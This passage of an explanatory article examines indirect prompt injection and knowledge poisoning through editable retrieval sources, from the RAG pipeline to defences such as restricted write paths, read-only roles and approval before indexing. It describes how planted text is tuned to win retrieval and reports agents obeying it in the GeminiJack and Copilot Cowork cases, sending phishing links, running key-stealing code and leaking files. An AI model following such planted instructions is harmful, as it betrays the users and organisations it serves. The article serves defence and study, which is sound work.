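# Indirect prompt injection through editable retrieval sources: restricted writes, version records, integrity review and recovery

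## How an editable document reaches a language model

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software built around large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI assistants. An attacker writes instructions into a document, web page or message that a model later reads while working for somebody else. The attack succeeds if the model follows them. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term when most work on prompt injection assumed that an attacker had to type into the chatbot directly.

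Assistants read other people's documents mainly through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software searches a document collection and places the passages it finds in the model's prompt, and the model answers from them. This lets the model use facts that are newer than its training data or private to one firm. When those facts change, someone can edit a page instead of retraining the model. Some collections are editable sources, meaning document stores whose text can be changed by people or programs other than the assistant's operator. Everyone who can edit such a source has some influence over what the model reads.

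In an invented example, a company's wiki holds 1,000 maintenance pages that 200 employees can edit, and technicians ask questions of an assistant that searches the wiki. A reviewer has approved version 41 of one page. On Monday at 09:00, an attacker who has hijacked an editor's account saves version 42, which contains instructions addressed to the assistant. The new text enters the assistant's search index at 10:00. On Tuesday, an honest colleague adds a correct phone number and saves version 43. She started from version 42, so the newest version contains both her useful correction and the attacker's instructions. Somebody notices the instructions on Wednesday at 16:00, after they have been in the index for 54 hours.

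### From the wiki page to the prompt

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides the standard RAG design into an offline phase, which prepares the documents, and an online phase, which answers each question. The offline phase starts with synchronisation, in which a program copies documents out of the wiki or drive and extracts their plain text. Loaders like those in the guide also keep the source address, page number, section title and a timestamp. Unstructured's *RAG Pipeline Best Practices for Enterprise Systems*, a vendor's guide, recommends that each run process only new and changed documents, to save computing costs. Such a run would collect version 42 because the page had changed, whether or not anyone had approved the change. *RAGit* (2026), a workbench for comparing RAG set-ups, saves time by storing each document's extracted text and reusing it in later runs with the same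 parser, but this leaves another copy outside the wiki's own history.

The software then cuts the text into chunks, the passages that it will index, search and place in the prompt. Embedding models, the next stage in the pipeline, accept only short inputs, typically up to 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The regulatory compliance pipeline in *From Naive RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval* (2026) uses chunks of 500 to 800 tokens. Neighbouring chunks often overlap slightly to preserve the continuity of definitions that span several paragraphs, as in the tax system of *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (2026). Overlap makes cleanup harder because a sentence near a boundary can appear in two chunks, and deleting one chunk leaves the other.

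Chunking is also where a page most easily loses its history. In the wiki, version 42 has an editor, a time of saving and a predecessor. A chunk has only the fields that a developer chose to copy onto it, and developers tend to copy what a citation needs:

- The baseline pipeline in *LARAG* (2026), a comparison of retrieval methods for hyperlinked technical documentation, keeps the source file and an identifier.
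- *ragR* (2026), a package for the R programming language, links each chunk to its source document and its position there.
- The tax system keeps a document identifier, a page range and, where there is one, a section title.
- For Microsoft's Logic Apps, a service for automating workflows, shahparth (2025) lists the page number, the page total and a marker for complete sentences in *Announcing Parse & Chunk with Metadata in Logic Apps*.

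None of these lists includes an author, an approver or a version. Dates appear more often, but they can mislead. Elastic, a search software company, shows sample output from a common document loader that includes a file's creation and last-modified dates. Both are 27 July 2024, although the file is an annual report on fiscal year 2023. This suggests that the dates record when somebody saved that copy of the file rather than when anyone wrote the text.

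Developers can avoid the loss by keeping this metadata with each chunk. The medical research system in *AI Co-Scientist for Knowledge Synthesis in Medical Contexts* (2026) extracts title, authorship, venue and year before it splits a document, and links every chunk to its parent. Unstructured advertises that it attaches author, timestamp and version to every chunk. However, the medical system takes the author from the name printed on a paper. For a page that 200 people can edit, it is more useful to record which account saved the version being split.

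Some metadata fields look like a record of a chunk's origin but are generated from its text. Microsoft's *RAG chunk enrichment phase* describes adding metadata after a document is split into chunks, and Microsoft's *Designing and developing a RAG solution* gives a title, a summary and keywords as examples. The software creates all three from the chunk's content, so whoever wrote the chunk also shaped its description. *Traceable Scholarship* (2026), which concerns research in the humanities, notes that one index may mix several editions of the same text, and that a chunk without its edition and page gives a reader only a weak source. The company's index could likewise mix versions 41 and 42 if the synchronisation job added new chunks but failed to remove the old ones.

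An embedding model next turns each chunk *c* into an embedding vector, *e* = *f*(*c*), a list of numbers that represents the chunk's meaning. The vector reflects only the text unless the developer includes other fields in the input. According to *Improving Contextual Retrieval for Long Documents using Semantic Chunking and Hybrid Retrieval* (2026), vector search alone can handle differences in time poorly, and adding timestamps or authorship helps keep obsolete information from spreading. The index stores each vector with the chunk's text and fields. It is a separate database from the wiki, so restoring version 41 in the wiki does not change the index until the next synchronisation.

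The online phase begins when a technician asks something. The software turns the question into a vector too and compares it with the stored ones. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, write the score of a text *T* for a question *Q* as

S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T)),

where f_Q and f_T are the encoders for questions and texts, which may be one and the same model. The usual choice for Sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), which runs from −1 to 1. The *k* texts with the highest scores go forward. Many systems add to this. The compliance pipeline, for instance, combines the vector score with keyword matching and then has a second model re-rank the results. All of these steps measure relevance, and none of them measures trust.

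A planted passage thus reaches the model only if fewer than *k* other chunks score higher. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) used *k* = 5 and 11 standard test collections, and found that ordinary questions never retrieved malicious text that had not been tuned for search. But they added this text as new items. An edit to an existing page is probably easier to retrieve, because the legitimate text around it already matches technicians' questions.

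Finally, the software joins the retrieved chunks, the question and the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) into a single text. In the compliance pipeline, the retrieved material comes to between 15,000 and 25,000 tokens, or 19 to 50 chunks at that chunk size. If the software leaves a chunk's author and version out of the prompt, the model cannot take them into account. David C (2025) of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that current models do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt.

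### Planted instructions and planted facts

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines direct prompt injection as an attack by the user, and indirect prompt injection as an attack by someone able to modify outside material that the model will take in. The victim of an indirect attack is often the user. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score applicants' CVs. Without ever accessing the recruiter's system, one applicant hides a line of text in their CV that instructs the model to approve the application.

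Greshake and colleagues claimed the first taxonomy and systematic analysis of such attacks, and later work, such as *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026), credits them with introducing the idea. They classified the attacks by harm, including data theft, fraud and the spread of malicious text between users, and separately by delivery route. An attacker can leave text where retrieval will find it, send it by email, or trick users into pasting it. The wiki edit is an example of the first route. On any route, the attacker can also hide the text, for instance inside an image. The team demonstrated attacks on Bing's chat assistant, code-completion engines and test applications built on GPT-4, and found that text on a web page could influence the Bing assistant even when the user could not see it. These demonstrations on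 early 2023 systems show that the attack is possible, but they do not measure how often it succeeded then or would succeed now.

Knowledge corruption can also reach the model through an edited document, but the attacker plants false facts rather than instructions. Changing a pressure limit in version 42 would be knowledge corruption, whereas adding an instruction for the assistant to send technicians to an outside website would be indirect prompt injection. In the attack defined by Zou and colleagues, the attacker picks a target question and a target answer, then adds texts to the collection so that the model gives that answer to that question. The search must retrieve each text for the question, and the model must produce the target answer when it has the text as context. With five planted texts per question in a collection of 2,681,468 clean ones, Zou and colleagues obtained the target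 answer for 97% of the questions in one widely used set.

That figure may not carry over to injection, because it measures how often a model repeated a planted falsehood, not how often it obeyed a planted command. It also comes from tests with five planted texts per question, whereas the wiki attacker has one page. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that the method works only when the retrieved results include more poisoned texts than texts with the correct answer. The attack it proposes, CorruptRAG, also aims to make the model give answers chosen by the attacker.

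Zou and colleagues distinguish their attack from prompt injection, partly because, they argue, injected instructions are easier to detect. The difference also matters for defence, since a filter that looks for commands will not catch a wrong pressure limit. The terms for the two attacks overlap, however. NIST files *PoisonedRAG* under indirect prompt injection, with the label "knowledge base poisoning", while Ahmed and colleagues use almost the same label for documents that contain hidden instructions. Readers of any experiment therefore have to check what the researchers planted and what they counted as success. The distinction matters less for controls on editing, because both attacks require someone to change a document.

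### Who can edit, and what the attacker lacks

Editable sources differ most in who can write to them. Public web pages, social media posts, product reviews and Wikipedia are the most open. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier study which conservatively estimated that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Email inboxes and support tickets accept text from anyone who can send a message, and the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre lists both among the carriers of indirect injection, along with web pages and documents. Company wikis, shared drives and private code repositories admit only members, but there may be hundreds of them, including programs that write automatically. Wikis and repositories normally keep every earlier version, but a public web page may change or vanish without leaving the assistant's operator any record.

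The attacker considered here can edit only one such source and cannot alter the model, read or change the system prompt, or write to the index directly. NIST calls this capability "resource control". It is modest, and researchers vary it in ways that affect their results. Zou and colleagues let the attacker add several texts but not read the collection or query the model; in one of their two settings, the attacker also knows the search model's internal parameters. Chang and colleagues allow only one planted item, and their attacker cannot read the collection either, but can send text to the embedding model and see the resulting vectors. Ahmed and colleagues let the attacker write through reviews, tickets or indexed web pages, and also question the chatbot without limit as an ordinary customer.

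Unlike some of these attackers, the one who hijacks an account in the invented company cannot inspect the embedding model. This attacker does have the advantage of normally being able to read the wiki, and so can choose a page that technicians consult often and match its wording. If the account also has access to the assistant, the attacker can test an edit by asking the assistant about it. The wiki's history will attribute version 42 to an employee who did not write it.

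## How an edit becomes an instruction the model follows

Saving version 42 of the wiki page harms nobody by itself. The attack works only if four things happen in turn:

1. The edited text enters the search index (I).
2. The search returns it for a question that somebody really asks (R).
3. The model adopts it, meaning that it treats the planted text as an instruction and tries to carry it out (A).
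4. The attempt has an effect, such as a leaked file or a technician who visits the attacker's website (E).

For a single question, the probability of success is

P(success) = P(I) × P(R | I) × P(A | I, R) × P(E | I, R, A),

where the vertical bar means "given that". If any factor is zero, the attack fails. A defence that halves one factor halves the result, as long as it leaves the others alone.

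Suppose, with invented numbers, that the edit has a 90% chance of reaching the index before anyone reverts it. The search returns it for 80% of questions about the machine that the page covers. The model then follows it 5% of the time, and 25% of those cases have the effect the attacker wants. The probability of success for one question is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.009, or just under 1%.

Technicians ask more than one question, however. If they ask 100 about this machine while the edit is in the index, and each outcome is independent of the others, the probability of at least one success is

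0.9 × [1 − (1 − 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.25)^100] ≈ 0.57.

The 0.9 is outside the brackets because the edit enters the index once, for all the questions. Independence is doubtful, though, since the model reads the same planted text every time. A 5% rate could also mean that one wording in 20 always works and the other 19 never do. A working text is almost certain to succeed at least once over 100 questions, so the probability in that case is only about 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. The same published rate of 5% is therefore consistent with either a 57% or a 4.5% risk from one edit.

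The factors also depend on each other, so multiplying rates from separate studies can mislead. When Chang and colleagues gave the attack text directly to GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, with no added words, it executed the planted code in 4% of runs. The rate was 26% when they added words to help the search find the text and the model received it through retrieval.

### Getting the search to return the text

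A planted text has to resemble a technician's question, or the search will not return it. It also has to contain the attacker's instructions, which usually resemble no question at all. Chang and colleagues deal with this by splitting the text into a trigger fragment *x*, which exists only to win the search, and an attack fragment *D*, which carries the attacker's aim. If *f* is the embedding model and the search returns *k* texts, the combined text gets through for a question *q* when

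sim(f(q), f(x ‖ D)) > c_k(q),

where ‖ joins the two fragments and c_k(q) is the score of the *k*-th best clean document. Chang and colleagues call c_k(q) the corpus competition level.

In PoisonedRAG, Zou and colleagues placed the question itself in front of the falsehood as a simple trigger. When Chang and colleagues reran the method on a standard question set with LLaMA-2-7B, planting one text instead of five, the success rate was 58% rather than 97%. Some of the difference may come from the choice of model, but the single-text figure better fits an attacker editing a wiki.

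For the main experiment, Chang and colleagues drew 100 questions from each of 11 test collections and planted one malicious item per question. Text without a trigger never reached the top five results, so they compared two kinds of trigger. The first, repeating the question, worked in some collections but only about 20% of the time in ArguAna, a collection of debating arguments. The second came from an automated search that tries many short strings and keeps those the embedding model places closest to the question. In seven collections, these triggers needed only five to ten tokens for near-perfect retrieval. In harder collections, such as ArguAna and the web-search collection MS MARCO, about 15 tokens typically raised the rate above 80%. Finding a trigger cost as little as $0.21 per question.

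Attack success depended on how many clean documents already answered the question well. The size of the collection made no visible difference. In the medical collection NFCorpus, which has 36,000 documents, the competition level averaged about 0.64 and every attack succeeded. In MS MARCO, which has 8.8 million, it averaged 0.75 for the questions where the attack succeeded and 0.82 where it failed.

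Simple defences at this stage gave little lasting protection. Rephrasing users' questions reduced the attack's success rate by less than ten percentage points in most collections. A filter for unnatural text flagged the planted items at first, but the researchers easily adapted the attack so that these items looked more natural than the clean documents.

An attacker who does not know which embedding model the company uses has a harder task. Chang and colleagues optimised triggers on one model and tried them on others, using a collection of financial questions. Triggers tuned on OpenAI's embedding model had an average retrieval rate of 74% on the other models, but those tuned on one of Alibaba's Qwen models were retrieved by OpenAI's model only 10% of the time. The team tested only vector search, and a string of oddly chosen words might fail against keyword matching or re-ranking.

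Editing a page that already ranks well removes most of these difficulties, because the page's legitimate text does the work of the trigger. Let *s* be the score of the original chunk for a common question, and *c* the score of the best chunk that the search leaves out. If the edit lowers the chunk's score by δ, the search still returns it as long as

s − δ > c.

With *s* = 0.84 and *c* = 0.76, which are also invented values, the planted sentences can lower the chunk's score by almost 0.08 before it drops out of the results. An attacker who adds a new document must raise its score much further to get it into the results. In one of Chang and colleagues' tests, attack fragments on their own scored as low as about −0.1 against the question.

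Editing a page that already ranks well has other advantages for the attacker. In the experiments, strong competition from other documents sometimes kept planted items out of the results, but it gives no protection when the attacker edits one of those documents. The attacker also does not need to know the embedding model. A real maintenance page should pass keyword matching and re-ranking, and it should match many phrasings of the same question, which matters because some assistants rewrite a question before searching. In Chang and colleagues' email tests, this rewriting helped reduce the repeated-question method's retrieval rate to 56% in one task.

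The page's original text helps the planted sentences get retrieved only if enough of it ends up in the same chunk when the software splits the page. Chang and colleagues tested no edits to existing pages, so their results do not show how large this advantage is.

### Why the model may follow it

Once the chunk is in the prompt, the model has to distinguish the operator's instructions from a stranger's. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns that many security professionals misjudge this step because they compare it with SQL injection. In that older attack, a visitor types text into a web form, the software pastes it into a database command, and the database runs part of the text as a command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the command so the database can never interpret it as an instruction.

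Language models have no built-in distinction between instructions and data. A model treats the whole prompt as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token from everything before it, whoever wrote it. Developers can try to add the distinction by marking retrieved text as data or by training the model to give priority to the operator's instructions. Both make an attack harder. David C is also wary of filters that block known attack phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

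David C prefers to describe a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges on the outsider's behalf. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that they can only reduce the risk from a language model. He concludes that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

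His argument is about guarantees, but a model without a guarantee can still resist most attacks. Resistance has improved quickly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, in which a single strong attack had a 4.7% success rate against Anthropic's Opus 4.5. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes a rate of 0.2% for the later Opus 5, on an indirect injection benchmark that may differ from the earlier one. The rate for Opus 4.8 on that same benchmark was 0.5%.

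Gray Swan has since launched its own public tracker, which it says it funds independently of the developers. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* give some of its results. The table combines these results with the figures from Anthropic. Because the two sets may come from different versions of the test, small differences between them mean little.

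| Model (developer) | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 2.0% | Schneier |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 5.5% | Schneier |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% | Schneier |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 64.7% | Fakti.bg |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | 94.3% | iAfrica |

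The choice of model can therefore change the adoption factor more than tenfold. This matters most to companies that run an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) on their own machines to keep documents private, because UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that open models generally did worse in these tests.

Repeated attempts help the attacker, but less than they would if each attempt were independent. Against Opus 4.5, the success rate rose from 4.7% on one attempt to 33.6% on ten and 63% on 100. With an independent 4.7% chance each time, 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 99% of the time. Some targets in the test evidently resisted almost every attempt, while others failed early. On the wiki, the attacker must save each new wording as an edit, which leaves a version in the page's history. An attacker who can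 test wordings on a similar assistant elsewhere avoids leaving this record. Otherwise, as David C notes, failed tool calls in the assistant's logs may reveal an attack that is still being refined.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, which OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, typed into the chat. In OpenAI's tests of indirect attacks, hidden in content that the model processed, the average success rate was 3.77%. The tests used different attacks, so the ratio of the two rates does not precisely measure the gap, but a company that looked only at the direct figure would badly underestimate the risk from its wiki.

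OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that earns rewards for finding failures, while the defending models earn rewards for resisting and finishing their tasks. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that one technique GPT-Red discovered fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time, and now works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-Red also succeeded in 84% of a set of indirect-injection scenarios against GPT-5.1, while human testers had succeeded in only a small share. A model's low failure rate against human attackers may therefore overstate how well it would resist a capable automated attacker.

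Tests from outside the developers support this, but show higher attack success rates for some models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%, with rates for individual models ranging from 0.5% to 8.5%. An attempt counted only if the model took the harmful action and met a requirement for hiding it from the user. However, the contestants could see the whole conversation, which someone editing a wiki page normally cannot. The organisers found that a model's family and training predicted its resistance better than its general capability did.

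The benchmark *INFUSE* (2026) reports an average attack success rate of 19.6%, with 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview and 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A low rate still needs checking. Haiku followed few planted instructions, but the share of its assigned tasks that it completed fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 3.2% because a spending limit cut its runs short, and *INFUSE* warns against reading this as resistance.

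Developers' own figures are hard to compare because each developer tests different things. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* compared their safety documents in spring 2026. Anthropic had published injection results for four settings, including coding and web browsing. OpenAI had published results for one, and Google none for its Gemini 3 models.

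Planted instructions may also be harder for a model to recognize in a maintenance wiki than in an average benchmark task. The wiki's pages are mostly instructions, so a planted step can look like part of a legitimate procedure. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, warned at the tracker's launch that attackers increasingly use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions.

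### What the model can do with the instruction

If an assistant only answers questions, the attacker usually needs a person to act on the answer. In the wiki example, the assistant might tell technicians to visit an outside website, but one of them still has to go there. An agent, meaning a model that plans steps and calls tools such as email or a file search, can carry out the attacker's instructions itself. According to David C, the worst case is that the attacker can do anything they could do with direct access to those tools.

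Chang and colleagues tested indirect prompt injection on email assistants built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. They planted one malicious email in a real person's mailbox from the published Enron archive and asked ten ordinary questions about the mailbox's contents, repeating each experiment five times. With their method, the assistant sent a phishing link to all of the user's contacts in 92% to 98% of runs, but ran a program that steals login keys in only 2% to 4%. They attribute the gap to GPT-4o's caution towards text that looks openly harmful and its readiness to complete routine email tasks. An attack is therefore more likely to succeed when its aim resembles the assistant's normal work.

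The same model was no longer cautious when the researchers divided the work between several cooperating agents, and it ran the key-stealing program in up to 80% of trials. They suggest that the agent that executes code received only a request from another trusted agent, not the planted email or the user's question. A model's resistance in a simple chat may therefore be a poor predictor of its resistance inside a larger system.

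Researchers have also demonstrated such attacks on commercial workplace assistants. In December 2025, Noma Security described GeminiJack, a flaw in Google's Gemini Enterprise. According to Noma's report, quoted in Security Affairs' *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration*, an attacker needed only a shared Google Doc, a calendar invitation or an email. When an employee later searched for something ordinary, such as company budgets, the assistant retrieved the planted instructions along with the real documents. The employee did not have to open the document or click on anything. SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* reports that the flaw could have let attackers steal emails, calendars and documents.

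GeminiJack meets all four conditions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* explains that an administrator chooses in advance which data sources the assistant may use, and the assistant can then access them for every user's questions. One shared document could therefore affect employees who had never heard of its author. Google has fixed the flaw. The reports establish that the attack was possible, but they describe a demonstration by researchers, not a known theft, and give no success rate.

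In May 2026, the security company PromptArmor published an attack on Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that can read a user's files and send messages. The details are in PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. Here the carrier was a skill file, a set of instructions that a user uploads to teach the agent a task, rather than a shared page. The attack ran as follows:

- The user uploaded a skill file found online, in which five of the 81 lines were malicious.
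- The user asked for a summary of the week's work, and the agent loaded the skill.
- Following the planted lines, the agent collected links that let anyone who has them download the user's files.
- It put the links inside the addresses of external images, in a Teams message to the user.
- When the user opened the message, Teams requested the images, and those requests carried the links to the attacker.

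According to Microsoft's documentation, the agent asks permission before it sends an email or posts in Teams, but PromptArmor found that it did not ask when the recipient was the user. Willison (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, attributes the leak to the combination of unapproved messages and automatically loaded images. An assistant that only answers questions could leak data the same way if its chat window loads images from outside addresses.

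The attack succeeded in all five of PromptArmor's trials, and the same text also worked with Claude Opus 4.7, the more advanced of the agent's two models. Five trials of one text cannot give a general rate, but they support the worked example's warning that a model can resist nearly every wording in a benchmark and still follow a particular one every time. The file type probably helped the attack too, because a model is supposed to follow a skill file. PromptArmor adds that scheduled tasks make the attack worse, because the planted lines take effect repeatedly with nobody watching. An agent that can write documents could also copy the planted lines into other pages.

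Both cases suggest limiting what the assistant can reach and do, whatever model it runs on. PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* ties the risk mainly to the data the agent can access and the actions it can take. David C recommends safeguards outside the model that limit those actions. He also passes on a rule from a discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. Under this rule, an assistant reading a page of the company's wiki that is open to 200 editors should have no power that the company would refuse to any one of them.

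## Restricting who can write

Restrictions on who can write are meant to stop planted text before it enters the search index, so they help regardless of which model the assistant uses. They work against both planted facts and planted instructions. But each restriction covers only some of the write paths, the routes by which text can enter or change in the document store or its index. The operator therefore needs a list of all of them.

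### Listing the write paths

One way to make the list is to start at the prompt and work backwards. For each store that the assistant searches, the operator asks which accounts can write to it, and then where each of those accounts gets its text. Each line of questions ends at a person or at an outside source. For the invented company, the list might look like this:

| Write path | Who can use it | What the wiki page's history shows |
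|---|---|---|
| Page editing | 200 employees, or anyone who hijacks one of their accounts | The edit, under the account's name |
| Shared templates | Anyone who can edit the template | Nothing; the template has its own history |
| Connectors that import drives, email or websites | Everyone who can write to those sources | At most, the import |
| Ticket form | Customers and strangers | Nothing |
| Synchronisation account | Anyone who has its password or maintains its software | Nothing |
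| Index administration | Administrators and their scripts | Nothing |
| AI agents that write back | The agent, and indirectly anyone whose text it reads | The edit, under the agent's or a user's name |

Templates are easy to overlook. A template is text that many pages include, so a single edit can change all of them. Wikipedia's protection policy lets only administrators and approved template editors change the riskiest templates.

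Attackers can also write to an agent's memory. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists three attacks that plant records there to affect what the agent later retrieves or does. Another attack hides its content in the step that loads files.

The list of who can write has to cover credentials as well as people, because users and programs can gain write access through logins that aren't their own. Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Oracle Poisoning*, describe a common arrangement in which an agent's tools all connect to a database through one shared login. If that login can write, so can every user of the tools, whatever their personal permissions. On cloud machines, local programs may also inherit a valid login left by someone's earlier session.

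An attacker can choose among the paths. If *eᵢ* is the effort of planting text through path *i*, the collection as a whole is protected only by

E = min(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ).

Requiring approval for wiki edits raises one of these values, but *E* stays the same if a stranger can still add text to the same index through the ticket form.

Kenneth Biba's integrity model, from the 1970s, forbids anyone to write to data that is more trusted than they are, or to read data that is less trusted. A store therefore deserves no more trust than the least trusted party able to write to it. The ban on reading is too strict for an assistant that has to read customers' tickets. A later variant allows such reading but lowers the reader's trust level afterwards, so an agent that had just read a ticket could no longer edit approved pages.

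### What read-only access stops

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues attacked a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as points (nodes) joined by labelled links. The graph uses about 42 million nodes to describe a large body of software, including which functions call each other. AI agents query it through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools. The attack is knowledge corruption, but like the wiki attack, it starts with write access.

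The team created 19 false nodes across five scenarios and altered an existing node in a sixth. In the main scenario, three new nodes made it appear that a program cleaned its users' input before passing it to a database, but the cleaning function did not exist. Before the attack, the agent had correctly said it could not confirm any such protection.

The researchers then asked nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google whether the program was safe from SQL injection, 30 times each. One trial timed out, and the models accepted the false claim in the other 269. That total includes six hedged answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose acceptance rate would be 80% without them.

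The yes-or-no question contributed to this result. When the team instead asked three of the models for an open assessment of the program's security, 3% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers relied on the false data, 7% of GPT-5-mini's and 55% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The same three models never accepted a fake node with a suspicious name and mostly rejected planted examples of visibly insecure code. The near-total success rate therefore applies to plausible falsehoods and direct questions.

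A session with read-only access cannot poison the graph, regardless of how sceptical the model is. The agents' tools had logged in to the graph with a shared credential that could write as well as read, although the database software already supported read-only roles. Assigning such a role typically takes one change to the connection settings and causes no false alarms. In contrast, instructions telling the models to verify or distrust tool results had no measurable effect.

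Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues identify three write paths that this change leaves open: the pipeline that fills the graph, direct administration of the database, and compromised software or data from a supplier. The change also stops agents that have a legitimate reason to write from doing so. The team assessed four other code-analysis products from public documentation, without attacking them, and found different paths in each. In one, someone with access to the automated build process could upload a false index. In another, a false entry in the assistant's memory could make it dismiss real vulnerabilities.

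The graph was also less protected than the software it was built from. Changing the software would have required a colleague's review and left a permanent record under the author's name, but anyone with the shared database login could change the graph. A company has the same problem if it controls edits to its wiki but lets many people write directly to the search index.

### Fewer editors and narrower rights

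Least privilege means giving each account only the rights its work requires. Suppose that only ten of the company's 200 editors maintain the machine pages, and that each account has an independent 1% chance of being hijacked in a year. If all 200 can edit those pages, the chance that an attacker gains at least one account able to change them that year is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If only the ten can, it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. The same principle applies to programs. The synchronisation account needs to read the wiki and write to the index, but not to edit wiki pages.

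Wikipedia sets editing restrictions for each page. Semi-protection limits editing to accounts that are at least four days old and have made at least ten edits. Extended confirmed protection requires 30 days and 500 edits, and full protection allows only administrators to edit. These thresholds stop throwaway accounts but would not stop someone who had hijacked a long-serving employee's account.

Wikipedia's protection policy generally forbids protecting a page before any disruption, because the encyclopedia depends on open editing. A company whose assistant might act on the first bad edit has less reason to wait. Wikipedia does make exceptions for its most prominent pages, such as the Main Page, which it protects permanently. A company could likewise start with the pages its assistant retrieves most often.

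Operators can also separate the right to add text from the right to change it. A retrieval source may be safer if new users can add pages but not edit existing ones, because an edit to an established page benefits from that page's search ranking and reputation. Wikipedia does the opposite, letting new users edit most articles but not create them. In *Oracle Poisoning*, agents that could compare the graph before and after the attack recognised a newly created node as suspicious. But when the attacker had altered an existing node, three models treated the change as an ordinary update and accepted the false data in 97% to 100% of trials, even though they could compare both versions.

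A ticket form or an agent could have permission to add records but not to change existing pages. Additions still need controls, since Chang and colleagues got new items into the search results by including a few well-chosen words in them. New items from less trusted accounts should wait for approval or go into a separate index.

### Approval before indexing

Research on RAG security offers little evidence about approval. Xu and colleagues surveyed 135 works from May 2020 to April 2026, of which 64 mainly present attacks and 56 mainly present defences. In 42 of the attack papers, the attacker starts by placing malicious content in a document collection, file, graph or memory before any search takes place. Only four defence papers focus mainly on the corresponding stage of defence, which the survey calls knowledge-base integrity, provenance and remediation. Two of those four trace a bad answer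 back to the passages that caused it, so they help after an attack. The other two concern the origin of stored text, and one of them also covers access control.

The 42 papers include both planted facts and planted instructions. The survey also has a separate category for instructions in retrieved text, which contains only one attack paper, by Greshake and colleagues. That count understates the research on such attacks, because the survey files each paper under the first point at which the attacker acts, and papers in which the attacker inserts instructions into the collection are counted among the 42.

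The search also required each title or abstract to include a term for RAG and a term for security, and experts then chose 132 of the 552 eligible works. The count would therefore leave out general research on database permissions or code review. The imbalance shows a shortage of studies on RAG systems, but tools for controlling edits already exist elsewhere.

Wikipedia's version is called pending changes. When a new or unregistered user edits a page with this protection, readers who are not logged in continue to see the last accepted version until a reviewer accepts the edit. While that edit is pending, later edits by ordinary established users wait too, which is useful for edits like version 43 that build on unreviewed text.

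A company copying this system would have to change two things. If no other edits are pending, an established user's edit appears immediately, so edits from a hijacked employee account would be published without review. Logged-in users also see the newest text whether or not anyone has reviewed it, so a synchronisation program that logged in and copied what it saw would put unreviewed edits into the index.

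In *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022) studied the software behind this kind of review by comparing activity in 17 language editions of Wikipedia before and after its introduction. The software was very effective at keeping low-quality edits out of public view. It had moderate effects at most on the amount and quality of contributions, despite critics' fears that it would drive contributors away. Some evidence suggested that it discouraged people without accounts. The software mainly screens for vandalism and careless editing, so the results may not apply to an attacker who makes an edit look legitimate.

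Code repositories use a stricter form of approval. Developers keep the official version of a program on a main branch, and they can protect it so that every change needs a colleague's approval. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes the settings on GitHub, a widely used host for repositories. Several of them close gaps that a document approval system could also have:

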